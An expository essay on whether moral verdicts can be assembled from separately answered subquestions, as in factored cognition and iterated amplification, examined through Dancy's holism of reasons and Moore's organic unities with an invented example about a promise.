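# Holism of reasons, organic unities and the assembly of moral verdicts from separate answers

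## What does it mean to assemble a moral verdict from separate answers?

Factored cognition is a method for answering hard questions. Someone splits the question into small subquestions, other people or AI models answer those with little or no view of the whole, and a last step combines their answers. The research non-profit Ought developed the idea as part of research on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people actually want.

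Arithmetic can clearly be split into small questions that are answered separately, and so can much research and programming, but it is less clear that ethics can. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that a fact which favours an act in one case may count against it in another. G. E. Moore held, early in the twentieth century, that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. If either is right, someone who answers a small moral question without seeing the rest of the case may give an answer that is sensible on its own but wrong for the case.

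### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the method with a thought experiment. A person with fifteen minutes at a computer can look things up, do calculations and weigh considerations, which is enough to answer a fair number of questions that need some research. But someone who has never studied physics will not work out in that time what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like. Now suppose this person can delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of herself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as she is and has fifteen minutes of its own time, but works so quickly that she gets the answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification.

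Every assistant can then be given the same power. If each of the hundred assistants has a hundred assistants, there are 10,100 helpers. At fifteen minutes each, they work about 2,500 hours in total, which is more than a year of full-time work. Another level adds a million helpers, and still nobody works for more than fifteen minutes. Ought wanted to know what such a tree of helpers could do, and whether there were any tasks it couldn't do.

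The method is distinctive because it restricts what each helper knows. Ought wanted to compose solutions from "small and mostly context-free contributions". An answer is context-free when the person who gives it cannot see the rest of the case. In the version Andreas Stuhlmüller presented in a talk (Ought 2018), each question has its own workspace, where a different person can take notes, ask subquestions or reply. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces.

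Multiplication is the easy case, because a person can work out seven times eight without knowing what the product is for. Stuhlmüller's example of a hard case was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader normally reaches such a problem after many simpler exercises that build up concepts and habits, and Stuhlmüller was not sure how a crowd of workers with fifteen minutes each could replace those exercises.

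Splitting a problem into separately answered pieces is an awkward way to think, and the motivation for it comes from AI. Developers usually train an AI system on its results and leave its reasoning unsupervised, so it is hard to be confident that all of the reasoning serves the task. Ought proposed supervising the reasoning itself. If a step takes a person a few minutes, and the record contains everything that person had to go on, a machine-learning system can learn to imitate the step and another person can check it. Developers can then apply what the system has learned repeatedly, in trees of reasoning too large for any group of people to work through. Any bad outcome would have to result from a series of steps that people endorse. Ought thought this was far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point. In later notes on the talk, Ought added that factored cognition is a research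 question about whether complex thinking can be split into small meaningful pieces, and not an approach to alignment on its own.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In this method, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of an AI model, and the model learns to predict those answers. Copies of the improved model then help the person answer somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

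Paul Christiano's HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is a related, idealised process. A person answers a question with access to a machine that answers exactly as that person would if given the same machine. The result is an endless tree of copies of one person, which Christiano offered as a precise way to specify a person's enlightened judgment.

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person who splits the question. The method worked with tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But they acknowledged that these experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among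 the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

Splitting questions, in a looser sense, has become ordinary engineering practice. Google says its search engine's AI Mode breaks a question into subtopics and sends out many queries at once. Anthropic, as quoted by Simon Willison, says that in its Research feature one agent makes a plan and creates other agents that search in parallel. Each of these has its own context window (the text a model can take in at one time) and passes a condensed version of its findings to the lead agent.

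In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) had a model write code that cuts up a long text and calls a model on the pieces. On a test whose answers depend on nearly every pair of entries in the text, GPT-5 on its own scored 0.1 and the recursive version scored up to 76. By October 2026, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, described delegation to fresh copies of the same model as the design behind frontier coding and research agents. The engineers designed these systems for searches, code and long documents, and success with those does not settle much about moral verdicts.

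### Where the context goes missing

In one round of iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, a person picks useful subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the person decides how to answer the original question after seeing those answers. Context can enter or be lost at any of these steps. The steps are worth considering separately because fixing a loss of context at one does not fix it at the others.

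Whoever chooses the subquestions often sees more of the case than anyone else in the process, though not always the whole. Christiano and colleagues imagine a question about a hundred-page design document, which a person might split up while looking only at small parts of the document. Such a split can leave out the very thing at issue. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes Xu and colleagues' finding that delegating subtasks helped with factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about, but nobody was asked whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. Better answers to the same subtasks would not have helped. Lyu and colleagues make the same complaint about the training of agents, where a reward for solving subtasks gives no information about whether they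 were the right subtasks to create.

An assistant answers using only the information in its subquestion. The same sensible person might answer yes to "Does a promise give someone a reason to do what she promised?" and hesitate over "Does a promise to help with a cruel prank give someone a reason to help?" The designer chooses how much of the case each assistant sees, and the phrase "mostly context-free" leaves that amount partly open.

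The remaining step, recombination, turns the subanswers into an overall verdict. A person can do this by judgment. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system, with subquestions about usefulness, cost and possible risks. They say that combining the answers requires value judgments about how to compare the benefits and which risks to accept. In their scheme, a person makes those judgments, at least at first, and the model is supposed to learn them from how the person combines the answers, since nobody has written the goal down anywhere else.

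A formula can also combine the separate answers. *MoReBench* (2025), a test by Chiu and colleagues of how AI models reason about moral dilemmas, pairs 1,000 scenarios with 23,018 criteria that experts in moral philosophy wrote. An AI judge gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a piece of reasoning meets each criterion. Each criterion has a weight between −3 and +3, and the score is essentially the weighted sum of the answers. This is far from context-free ethics, because the test grades reasoning rather than acts, and the experts wrote each set of criteria for one scenario, so the criteria already reflect much of the context. But the final step is still addition, and each criterion's weight stays the same whichever other criteria the reasoning meets.

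### Ana's promise

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) divides moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, converting them into considerations, weighing the considerations that conflict, and recommending an act that coheres with the weighing. A procedure that assembles a verdict from separate answers would add up these considerations, which philosophers call contributory or pro tanto reasons. A contributory reason counts for or against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. If Ana has promised to meet a friend for lunch, the promise is a reason to go, and it remains one even if she rightly breaks it to take an injured child to hospital.

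A reason's valence is whether it counts for or against the act, and its weight is how much it counts. In the numbers below, the sign gives the valence and the size gives the weight. The verdict is what Ana ought to do, given all the reasons.

Philosophers also speak of the value of things and states of affairs, as distinct from reasons for acts. The intrinsic value of something is the value it has in itself, apart from its effects. Money is useful for what it buys, but many people think that pleasure is good and suffering is bad even if nothing comes of them. Value and reasons are closely related, since it is natural to think that we have a reason to do an act if it would produce something good in itself.

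Suppose Ana has promised to drive Ben to a neighbour's house, and Ben is going there to frighten the neighbour for fun. To decide whether Ana should drive him, someone splits the question into three subquestions and sends each to a different assistant, without telling any of them about Ana, Ben or the neighbour. The figures they return are invented for illustration.

| Subquestion, as the assistant receives it | Subanswer |
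|---|---|
| How much does having promised to do something count for or against doing it? | +3 |
| How much does it count for or against an act that it will give someone pleasure? | +2 |
| How much does it count for or against an act that it will cause someone distress? | −4 |

To recombine the answers, we add them, and a total above zero means that Ana should drive Ben to the neighbour's house. Three plus two minus four is +1, so by this procedure Ana should drive him there.

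Hardly anyone will accept that, yet it is hard to say which assistant made the mistake. Promises generally count in favour of doing what one promised, pleasure generally counts in favour of whatever produces it, and distress generally matters more than a bit of fun. Changing the score for distress from −4 to −6 would bring the total to −1 and keep Ana at home, but the assistant who deals with distress cannot tell this case from any other. That assistant would have to return −6 for every act that causes distress, including many where −4 was about right.

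Giving distress more weight also leaves an odd result in place. If distress is scored at −4, as before, and Ben takes no pleasure in the neighbour's fear, the sum is 3 − 4 = −1, and Ana should not drive him. So in the original case, Ben's enjoyment of the fear makes it right to drive him there. With a heavier weight, he would have to enjoy the fear more before driving him became right, but the case for driving him would still grow stronger the more he enjoyed it. Most people would say that his enjoyment makes the outing worse, or at least does nothing to justify it.

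Dancy's and Moore's ideas suggest different accounts of the error. On Dancy's account, pleasure is usually a reason in favour, but here it may be no reason or a reason against. On Moore's, pleasure taken in someone's distress may form a whole that is worse than the pleasure and the distress counted separately. The promise may not count in favour either, given what Ana promised to help with.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of Christiano's proposal, describes a person who hands out parts of a job to copies of an AI assistant. The hope is that, because each copy acts in each decision as a human assistant would, the whole system will keep to the person's values. Ana's case bears on this hope because a sensible person might give each of the subanswers but would reject the verdict. Cotra lists the inference among the conditions the scheme seems to need, and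 says that Ought was gathering evidence on it.

None of this yet shows that splitting a moral question is a mistake in general. The person who chose the subquestions could have asked what exactly Ben would be enjoying. The assistants could have heard more of the story, or someone at the end could have looked at the three figures, remembered the purpose of the trip and ignored the total.

Some general results also support splitting. Ought pointed out that its tree of workspaces can run any algorithm, so if it fails on a problem, the reason must be that people working in short stretches could not come up with the right program. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) similarly proves that any computable problem can be decomposed recursively across isolated language model contexts, and that each part can need exponentially less context than a single undivided model would.

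If some definite procedure leads from a full description of Ana's situation to the right verdict, then some way of splitting the question also leads there. It is very uncertain whether ethics has such a procedure. Even if it does, the proof shows only that a suitable decomposition exists. People might never find it, and its subquestions might look nothing like "how much does a promise count?". It remains open whether the fault in Ana's case lies in splitting the question at all or in this way of splitting it, where each subquestion is answered without context and the answers are then added up.

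## Can the same fact count for an act in one case and against it in another?

The assistant who scored Ana's promise at +3 assumed that a promise counts in favour of keeping it, whoever made it and whatever they promised. Jonathan Dancy denies this. He holds that whether a promise counts in favour depends on the rest of the case, so the question that assistant received has no general answer.

Dancy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, defines his holism of reasons as the doctrine that what is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. This is a claim about what is possible, and it covers every reason. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, states it more exactly. If a feature of an act, described in non-moral terms, gives a reason for or against the act in some possible situation, then there is another possible situation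 in which the same feature gives a reason in the opposite direction or no reason at all. Berker adds that the feature may have to be one that can be described in a finite and helpful way. Otherwise a critic could easily refute holism by building a complete description of one situation into the feature, such as being a lie told in exactly these circumstances, so that it could not count differently in other circumstances.

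Dancy calls the opposing view atomism. An atomist holds that if a fact is a reason in one case, it is a reason with the same valence in every possible case where it occurs. A holist holds that every reason can change its valence. Both views could be false, since it may be that some reasons can change and others cannot, and much of the later debate concerns this middle ground.

Holism is easy to confuse with claims that nobody disputes. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, complains that particularists often accuse their opponents of denying truisms, such as that attention to the details of a case is vital. An atomist can agree that a lie is wrong in one case and right in another because a life is at stake in the second. The atomist claims only that an act's being a lie counts against it in both cases.

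W. D. Ross, whose book *The Right and the Good* appeared in 1930, is the usual example of someone who takes details seriously without being a holist. Ross listed seven "prima facie duties", among them keeping promises. By this he meant roughly contributory reasons, though the phrase misleadingly suggests things that merely look like duties at first glance. In his view, the fact that an act would keep a promise always counts in its favour. He also thought that there are no general rules for how much each duty matters when they conflict. On Berker's reading, the valence of Ross's reasons is fixed, but their weight varies from case to case.

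Even Ross's view is a problem for the table in Ana's case. A follower of Ross would accept the assistants' plus and minus signs but would not assign the figures without seeing the case. The figures could be right in every case only if reasons kept their weight as well as their valence, which is a stricter atomism than Ross's. Dancy would reject the fixed signs too, because he denies that reasons must keep their valence.

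### Red objects, stolen books and squashed worms

Dancy's best-known example is about belief rather than morality. If something in front of you looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose you believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. The red look is now a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy insists that it is no longer any reason to believe that the thing is red, not even a small one outweighed by what you know about the drug.

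Dancy thinks that reasons for acting behave in the same way. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it. But if the law regulates a part of private life that it should leave alone, the illegality may be a reason to do it, as a protest. Selim Berker's course handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) collects further cases from Dancy's books. If I have borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from the library. A promise gives me a reason to do what I promised, but not if I made it under duress. The pleasure an act would give someone normally counts in its favour, but when Little Joe squashes worms in the rain for fun, Dancy thinks that Joe's pleasure is a reason against doing it. Similarly, pain normally counts against an act, but if every right action grieves Satan, his grief is no reason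 against acting rightly.

These cases are not equally strong. The duress case is hard to resist, because hardly anyone thinks that a kidnapper has even a small claim to money that a victim promised at gunpoint. The stolen book case is about as strong. The illegality case seems weaker, since one could say that being a protest favours the act, and that its illegality only helps to make it a protest. The worms case is the hardest to accept, because the pleasure has to count against the act instead of for it, whereas the coerced promise only has to stop counting as a reason.

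### Enablers, disablers and Ana's promise

Dancy explains how a fact can lose its force by distinguishing several roles that facts can play. Suppose Ben needs a lift for an innocent purpose, and Ana has promised to drive him to the doctor.

| Role | What a fact in this role does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Favourer | Counts in favour of the act | Ana promised to drive Ben |
| Enabler | Makes another fact a reason | Ana made the promise freely |
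| Disabler | Stops another fact from being a reason | Ben tricked Ana into promising |
| Intensifier | Strengthens the reason that another fact gives | Nobody else can drive him |
| Attenuator | Weakens the reason that another fact gives | He could easily take the bus |

Only the favourer is itself a reason to drive Ben. If someone asked Ana why she was driving him, she could sensibly say "because I promised", but it would be strange to say "because nobody forced me to promise". The roles can also be layered, with enablers of enablers and attenuators of intensifiers. Berker adds "flippers", facts that turn what would have been a reason for an act into a reason against it.

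Disabling a reason is different from outweighing it. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), uses the example of a remark that is funny but would also give offence. One could think that the offence outweighs the humour, so that the humour is a reason to make the remark but the offence is a stronger reason not to. Or one could think that the offence disables the humour, so that what would otherwise be a reason to make the remark is no reason at all.

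Whether a reason is outweighed or disabled can make a practical difference, because an outweighed reason usually still has some force. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, points out that if I rightly break a promise to you because of some more pressing responsibility, I still owe you at least an apology. When Ana misses lunch to take an injured child to hospital, she should explain herself to her friend. If she refuses to drive Ben to the neighbour's house because he is going there to frighten the neighbour, she doesn't seem to owe him anything, which suggests that the purpose of the trip has disabled her promise. The test is not conclusive, as people apologise for all sorts of things, but it picks out a difference that a simple list of pros and cons would not show.

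The difference also affects the sum, because an outweighed reason keeps its figure while a disabled reason has a figure of zero. The assistants arrived at 3 + 2 − 4 = +1. If the cruelty of the trip disables the promise, the sum becomes 0 + 2 − 4 = −2, and Ana should stay at home. If the cruelty also makes Ben's pleasure count against the trip, as in the case of the worms, the sum is 0 − 2 − 4 = −6. The trip then becomes worse the more Ben enjoys the neighbour's fear, which removes the earlier odd result.

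Addition works perfectly well here once the figures are right. On this account the mistake came earlier, when two assistants scored a promise and a pleasure without knowing where Ben was going. (Dancy also denies that reasons always combine by addition, but that is a separate claim, and someone could accept holism without it.)

The assistants may also be unable to find out what a promise counts for in itself. Ross thought that once we recognise that a promise counts in favour of an act in one case, we can see directly that it must do so in every case. Dancy asks how that is supposed to work. The standard answer, he says, is that a feature matters in a given case if it would decide the issue wherever it was the only relevant feature. But that is true of every feature, since the only relevant feature always decides the issue. If we drop the word "relevant", we have to imagine an act with just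 one feature, such as an act that is kind and nothing else, and there is no such act. Dancy compares this to measuring a footballer's contribution to today's win by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field. Answering a context-free subquestion is a similar exercise. An assistant who must say how much a promise counts, with the rest of the case removed, will probably fill in an ordinary background and answer for that.

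### The argument from belief, everyday choices and art

According to Berker's handout, Dancy has relied less on moral examples since about 2000 and more on an argument from other kinds of reason. He says that reasons for belief are holistic, and so are ordinary non-moral reasons for action and reasons in art. He finds it incredible that moral reasons should have a different logic from the rest, so he concludes that they must be holistic too.

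Dancy says that nobody has ever thought of denying the premise about belief, which rests on the example of the colour-switching drug. Berker doubts this. A few philosophers would say that the red look still gives a reason to believe that the thing is red, and that knowing about the drug gives a stronger reason against. Many more would say that the look was never the basic reason. Hooker suspects that the full reason is the look together with the belief that conditions are normal. One example also cannot show that all reasons for belief are holistic, and this one may be unrepresentative. It is easy to imagine a drug that reverses colours, but much harder to imagine something that would reverse whatever reason I have to believe that I exist, or that one plus two is three.

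Dancy observes that the absence of other people is sometimes a good reason to go to a place and sometimes a good reason to stay away. A candidate's eagerness for a job can likewise count for or against hiring her. Hooker has a plausible reply to both examples. A secluded spot offers pleasure and time to think in the sunshine, but may be terrifying in the middle of the night. In Hooker's view, the real reasons are that going would benefit you or harm you, and these always count the same way. The candidate's eagerness is evidence either that she will work hard or that nobody else will employ her, and the same evidence can support different conclusions in different settings. This reply depends on Hooker's view that all good reasons for action are either moral or self-interested, which a holist need not accept.

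The premise about art is probably the safest of the three. A metaphor can be effective in one context and trite in another, and few critics would say that a metaphor improves every poem it appears in. But an atomist can reply that the reason to use the metaphor was its aptness, and that aptness is always a merit.

Dancy moves from these other reasons to moral reasons by arguing that nobody knows how to tell the two apart, so it would be peculiar if they worked in deeply different ways. Hooker thinks there may well be such differences between reasons for belief and reasons for action. For instance, an outweighed reason for belief seems to lose all its force, whereas someone who breaks a promise for a stronger reason still owes an apology. He also thinks an analogy with belief is too weak to support a conclusion that most moral philosophers find very hard to accept.

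On balance, the argument shows little more than that holism about moral reasons is a coherent possibility. That may be all Dancy needs. A TLS review of his book notes that he officially claims only that the logic of reasons allows them to vary from context to context, and that it would take a further argument to show that they do. He uses this claim to support particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on a supply of moral principles. But to decide whether to trust the assistants' answers, we need to know whether promises and pleasures actually vary as reasons, and for that we have to go back to the cases.

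### Does Ben's pleasure still count a little?

One can resist the cases by denying that the reasons in them have changed. Hedonistic utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, think that all pleasure counts in favour of an act, including Joe's pleasure in squashing worms. They can explain why many of us feel otherwise by saying that we disapprove of Joe for enjoying this, and mistake our judgment about him for a judgment about what he does.

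Hooker discusses a related argument by the philosopher Noah Lemos about a wicked man who deserves no pleasure but gets it from cruelty. Lemos argues that this is so bad precisely because the man receives a benefit he ought not to have, and that the pleasure could not be an undeserved benefit unless it were good. Hooker is not convinced, because a pleasure might benefit the man without having any moral value. But he takes seriously the idea that the injustice of such a benefit always at least cancels its value, which leads us to conclude mistakenly that it had no value in the first place.

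Examples alone are unlikely to refute this position, since its defenders can usually reach the same verdict as everybody else by finding a stronger reason on the other side. But they have to accept the odd result that, in Ana's case, enough enjoyment on Ben's part would make the trip right. Berker thinks outright denial is plausible for only a few of Dancy's cases. Insisting that a promise made at gunpoint still counts for something has little appeal.

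### "I freely promised"

Critics more often agree with Dancy about what changes from case to case but say he has misdescribed the reason. On their view, when Ana promises to drive Ben to the doctor, her reason to drive him is that she freely promised to do something permissible. That longer fact is always a reason. If Ben had forced the promise out of her, she would never have had this reason, rather than having one that lost its force.

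Ridge and McKeever name Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz as defenders of such views, on which what Dancy calls reasons, enablers and disablers are all parts of one larger reason. In Hooker's version, the fact that an act would keep a morally permissible promise obtained without coercion or deception always counts in its favour. He suggests that, similarly, non-sadistic pleasure always counts in favour of an act and sadistic pleasure always counts against it.

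Raz reaches a similar view by thinking about explanation. In *The truth in particularism* (Raz, 2000), he holds that something must explain any difference between a good action and a bad one. If a promise is a reason in one case and not in another, something explains that difference too. Garrett Cullity, setting out Raz's argument in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), reports that it seems wrong to leave whatever explains the difference out of the reasons, since reasons are supposed to be whatever counts for or against the act. In *Reasons*, Raz adds that people who cite a reason normally mention only part of a complete reason and refer implicitly to the whole.

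Dancy's main reply is that this process of expansion only guarantees that there is a reason somewhere in the description. We begin with the promise, add that the promised act is not immoral and that there was no duress, and continue until nobody can think of a further exception. In Dancy's view, the absence of duress is not itself a reason to drive Ben to the doctor, and combining it with the promise does not create a further reason. Berker answers that this assumes what it is meant to prove, because Hooker and the others never agreed that the bare promise was a reason to which they were adding conditions; they think it was only part of a reason.

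Dancy also worries that the expansion will continue until it includes nearly every fact about the situation, which would make the resulting reasons useless for deciding what to do. Berker finds it difficult to think of more than three or four conditions for any of Dancy's cases. Dancy says that nothing guarantees a stopping point, even if there happens to be one, but Berker points out that this shows only that reasons need not be invariant, not that each of them can vary.

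Cullity has a better defence of Dancy on this point. He argues that a person's reason for doing something must be able to figure in the explanation she would give herself for doing it if she were rational, and that explanations leave out what is normal. Suppose the trees beside a vineyard usually flower before the grape harvest, but this year they did not. The lack of flowers may help to explain why birds did so much damage to the grapes. If the trees never flower that early, the lack of flowers does not explain the damage, even though it may still be true that early flowers would have saved the grapes. Similarly, suppose a woman is going to the pub because she will enjoy it. She would not go if her enjoyment were going to be malicious, but the absence of malice is not part of why she is going.

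This seems right about how people think. Hooker can reply that it concerns what is worth mentioning, and he does say that people usually leave normal conditions unstated. In a later paper he suggests that the distinction between reasons, enablers, disablers and the rest is unnecessary. However, Ridge and McKeever mention a worry about Hooker's side. If reasons are large bundles of facts, the same reason will seldom occur twice, and it may no longer be clear that people act for reasons at all.

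Much of this dispute does not affect whether one can split up a moral question. Cullity observes that both sides can agree about when a person has a reason and disagree only about what the reason is. Coercion may disable the promise, or it may mean that the real reason was never there. Either way, an assistant who hears only that someone made a promise cannot know whether to return +3 or 0. The critics do point to a possible remedy, which is to make the subquestion about free promises to do permissible things.

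### Reasons that depend on other reasons

Some critics concede that the reasons in Dancy's examples vary from case to case but say that he chose the wrong examples. Dancy illustrates their position with the fact that his son Hugh is expecting him in London, which sometimes gives him a reason to go there and sometimes does not. When it does, the reason may derive from the duty to keep promises, because he promised to go. Ross distinguished derived from underived duties, so a defender of Ross can say that derived reasons vary while underived ones stay the same.

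A few of Dancy's cases look derivative. He notes that having done something before is sometimes a reason to do it again and sometimes a reason not to, but presumably we care about repetition only because it can be boring or keep up a tradition. People who think that all reasons rest on the agent's desires would call all of Dancy's examples derivative.

Crisp locates the constant reasons in the virtues. Telling a lie is sometimes dishonest and sometimes not, and breaking the law is sometimes unjust and sometimes what justice requires. In each pair of cases the ultimate reason, honesty or justice, counts in the same direction. Dancy replies that the virtues vary as well. It may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow while he works, but its being considerate is no reason to do it, and circumstances sometimes call for a cruel response. The torturer example is fairly convincing, but the cruelty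 example is less so, because one could easily say that the response was justified despite being cruel.

Berker notes that for most of the cases this reply depends on the previous one. It takes both Ana's promise and the absence of coercion to make driving Ben the keeping of a free promise, which brings us back to saying that the promise was only part of the reason.

Even if Crisp is right, his view would not help the assistants much, because it moves the need for context to a different subquestion. Suppose one of them is asked "How much does it count in favour of an act that it is kind?" and can safely answer that it always counts in favour. Whoever has to say whether it would be kind to drive Ben to the neighbour's house still needs to know why he is going.

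### Reasons that never change sides

In *Ethics without reasons?* (2007), a discussion of Dancy's 2004 book, Crisp distinguishes two versions of holism. Strong holism rules out invariant reasons, which count the same way in every case, while weak holism allows for some. He challenges the strong version by suggesting that the fact that an action causes suffering to a non-rational being always counts against the action.

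This is a shrewd choice because the familiar cases in which suffering seems not to count involve things like just punishment, consent, or a villain who is upset that someone did the right thing. An animal that cannot reason cannot deserve punishment, agree to be hurt or resent a good deed. It may be right to cause a dog pain to treat its injury, but the pain still counts against the treatment, and a vet who could avoid it would have a reason to do so. Chappell argues similarly that if there is something to be said against every killing of an innocent that we can imagine, this is either an astounding coincidence or the result of a general rule.

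Berker reports Dancy's concession that there may be a "privileged few" invariant reasons, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain. Dancy argues that such reasons would be invariant because of what they are about, not because reasons as such have to be. Berker objects that this would let someone claim to be a holist while believing that pleasure always counts for an act, that pain always counts against it and that nothing else counts at all.

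Strong holism therefore looks hard to defend, but the coerced promise is still a good example against atomism. Dancy suggests that once we admit that some reasons vary, we have no grounds for assuming that any given reason does not. Hooker replies that the same argument works in reverse, starting from the reasons that do not vary. He seems right, so the useful question is which reasons vary.

Cullity defends weak particularism about reasons, his name for the view that some considerations change their valence and others never do. A person can enjoy almost anything, including things that nobody should enjoy, just as a person can promise to do almost anything and a law can require almost anything. Cullity calls descriptions such as "I would enjoy it" and "I promised" content-neutral, because they leave open what the enjoyment or the promise is directed at. When it is directed at something bad,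 the consideration fails to be a good reason. He treats lying in much the same way, holding that there is no reason not to lie to a murderer at the door about where his victim is, because the murderer's project deserves no respect.

The same idea lets us construct reasons whose valence doesn't change from case to case, by including the bad content in the description. According to Cullity, inflicting suffering on others for your own enjoyment always counts against an act, and so does stealing or annoying someone for enjoyment. Even if someone has to hurt an evil megalomaniac to save the world, it would still be wrong to make him suffer for the fun of it.

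Ana's assistants received questions that left out what each act involved. One had to score "having promised to do something" without being told what was promised, and the difficulty lay in that missing detail. Another had to score giving "someone pleasure" without being told what the pleasure was in. The question about distress has the same gap, since a bully may be distressed when someone stops him.

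Promises are still obviously different from, for example, the colour of someone's shoelaces. One can perhaps invent a situation in which shoelace colour is a reason to do something, but nobody would put it on a list of things that matter. Hicks (2014) describes a long-running complaint by McKeever and Ridge that particularists treat such different reasons as if they were of the same kind. Dancy responds that some considerations are default reasons. Pain counts against an act without anything further to make it count, and when it doesn't count, there must be an explanation of why not. Shoelace colour, by contrast, needs something to turn it into a reason. Cullity's "presumptive reasons" are similar to default reasons, in that they are contributory reasons unless something undermines them.

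In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge argue that nearly all ways of drawing this distinction are either implausible or too weak to help. Still, something like default status would explain why the assistants' answers sounded so sensible. Each assistant gave a default, and +3 is a reasonable default for a promise. But they couldn't tell from the subquestion whether the default held in this case.

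### How much holism does the problem need?

A procedure like the one in Ana's case can go wrong even if strong holism is false. It can do so whenever the facts in the subquestions change valence because of something in the case that the subquestions leave out. Weak holism about promises and pleasures is therefore sufficient, and Dancy and Cullity both accept that much. Hooker would not call it holism, but he agrees that coerced promises have no moral force, which is enough for the problem to arise.

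Even if strong holism were true, it would not show that every split goes wrong. It is a claim about possible cases, and the relevant ones might be so remote that nobody who uses the procedure ever meets them.

How far the problem extends therefore depends on what the assistants have to judge. If they judged only considerations like Crisp's and Cullity's, such as suffering inflicted for fun, they could get the plus and minus signs right without seeing the case. They might still get the figures wrong because, as Ross held, a reason can keep its valence while its weight depends on the circumstances. The problem is smallest for hedonistic utilitarians, who think that pleasure always counts in favour and pain always counts against, each in proportion to its amount. On their view, Ana's assistants would only have to know how much pleasure and distress the trip would cause.

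## Can a whole be better or worse than its parts taken together?

If Dancy is right about reasons, two of the assistants in Ana's case gave the wrong figures. On Moore's view, the total could be wrong even if every figure were right, because the value of a whole situation may differ from the sum of the values of its parts.

Moore was writing about intrinsic value, not reasons for acts. To apply his idea to Ana's case, we can treat the +2 for Ben's pleasure and the −4 for the neighbour's distress as intrinsic values. We can leave out the promise, because it matters as a reason and not as a good state of affairs.

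### Unseen beauty

Moore states his principle in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). We must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He calls a whole organic if its intrinsic value differs in amount from that sum. Admirers of Hegel also called things organic when their parts depended on one another like the organs of a body, or when the parts supposedly had no meaning outside the whole, but Moore uses the word only for the difference in value.

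Moore's main example is awareness of something beautiful. He thinks a beautiful object that nobody perceives has little or no value, whereas being aware of it has great value. The value of awareness in itself cannot explain the difference, because we are aware of things all day and most of this awareness is worth little. Reading a bus timetable, for example, is not a great good, and the timetable is not bad enough to cancel out a great good in our awareness of it. So the object and the awareness each have little value by themselves, but together they make up a whole of great value.

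Moore was certain that a whole can be better or worse than its parts taken together. He thought two good things could together be worth far more than the sum of their separate values, and that two bad things could together be much worse than that sum. He was less sure whether adding something bad could ever improve a good whole, but he did not rule it out. This is easy to accept in art. The encyclopedia entry *Organic Unities* points out that an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful.

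Moore also held that a part "retains exactly the same value" inside a whole as outside it. When someone looks at a great painting, her awareness belongs to a far more valuable whole than when she looks at a timetable, but the awareness by itself is worth no more. He says that concluding the awareness must have become valuable too would be like concluding that each of two stones is two because together they are two.

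In *Moore in the Middle*, Hurka (2003) traces this claim to Moore's view that a thing's intrinsic value can depend only on what it is like in itself, not on its relations to other things. Moore first stated this view explicitly in 1922, but he was already relying on it in 1903. One person's pleasure in a friend's good luck and another's pleasure in a neighbour's fear could be exactly alike in themselves, and Moore then has to say that they are equally good.

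Moore's test for intrinsic value is to ask whether a thing would be good if it existed entirely by itself. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, agrees with Noah Lemos that this is impossible if taken literally, since a person's pleasure cannot exist without that person. They amend the test to considering the thing without thinking about its surroundings. The assistant who scored pleasure at +2 was judging it in much the same way, which is how to find out what a part is worth if Moore is right.

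### When something bad makes things better

Moore's most surprising examples contain something bad. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he argues that punishing a wicked person can make a situation better, apart from any good effects, even though the pain is bad.

Moore thinks that the combination of a crime and its punishment can itself contribute something good. To use invented figures, if the crime is worth −10, the pain of the punishment −3 and the combination +5, the total is −10 − 3 + 5 = −8, which is better than the −10 of an unpunished crime. Without the combination's contribution, the total would be −13, and punishing the criminal would make things worse.

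Later in *The Ideal*, Moore calls the +5 the combination's value "as a whole", which arises only from putting the parts together. He calls the −8 its value "on the whole", which also includes the values of the parts. So someone can say that a punished crime is good as a whole and still bad on the whole. Moore saw no reason to think that a crime and its punishment are ever positively good on the whole.

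With +5 for the combination, punishment improves matters only if the pain is less than 5 units bad. If the pain were worth −7, the total would be −12, and it would be better to leave the crime unpunished. Moore agrees that too much pain may make things worse on the whole.

He also makes the bolder claim that a crime and its punishment may together be less bad than either would be alone. In this example the total would have to be better than −3, so the combination would have to contribute more than +10. That is hard to believe, but the argument for punishing an actual criminal does not depend on it. The crime has already happened, so the only comparison that matters is between punishing it and leaving it unpunished.

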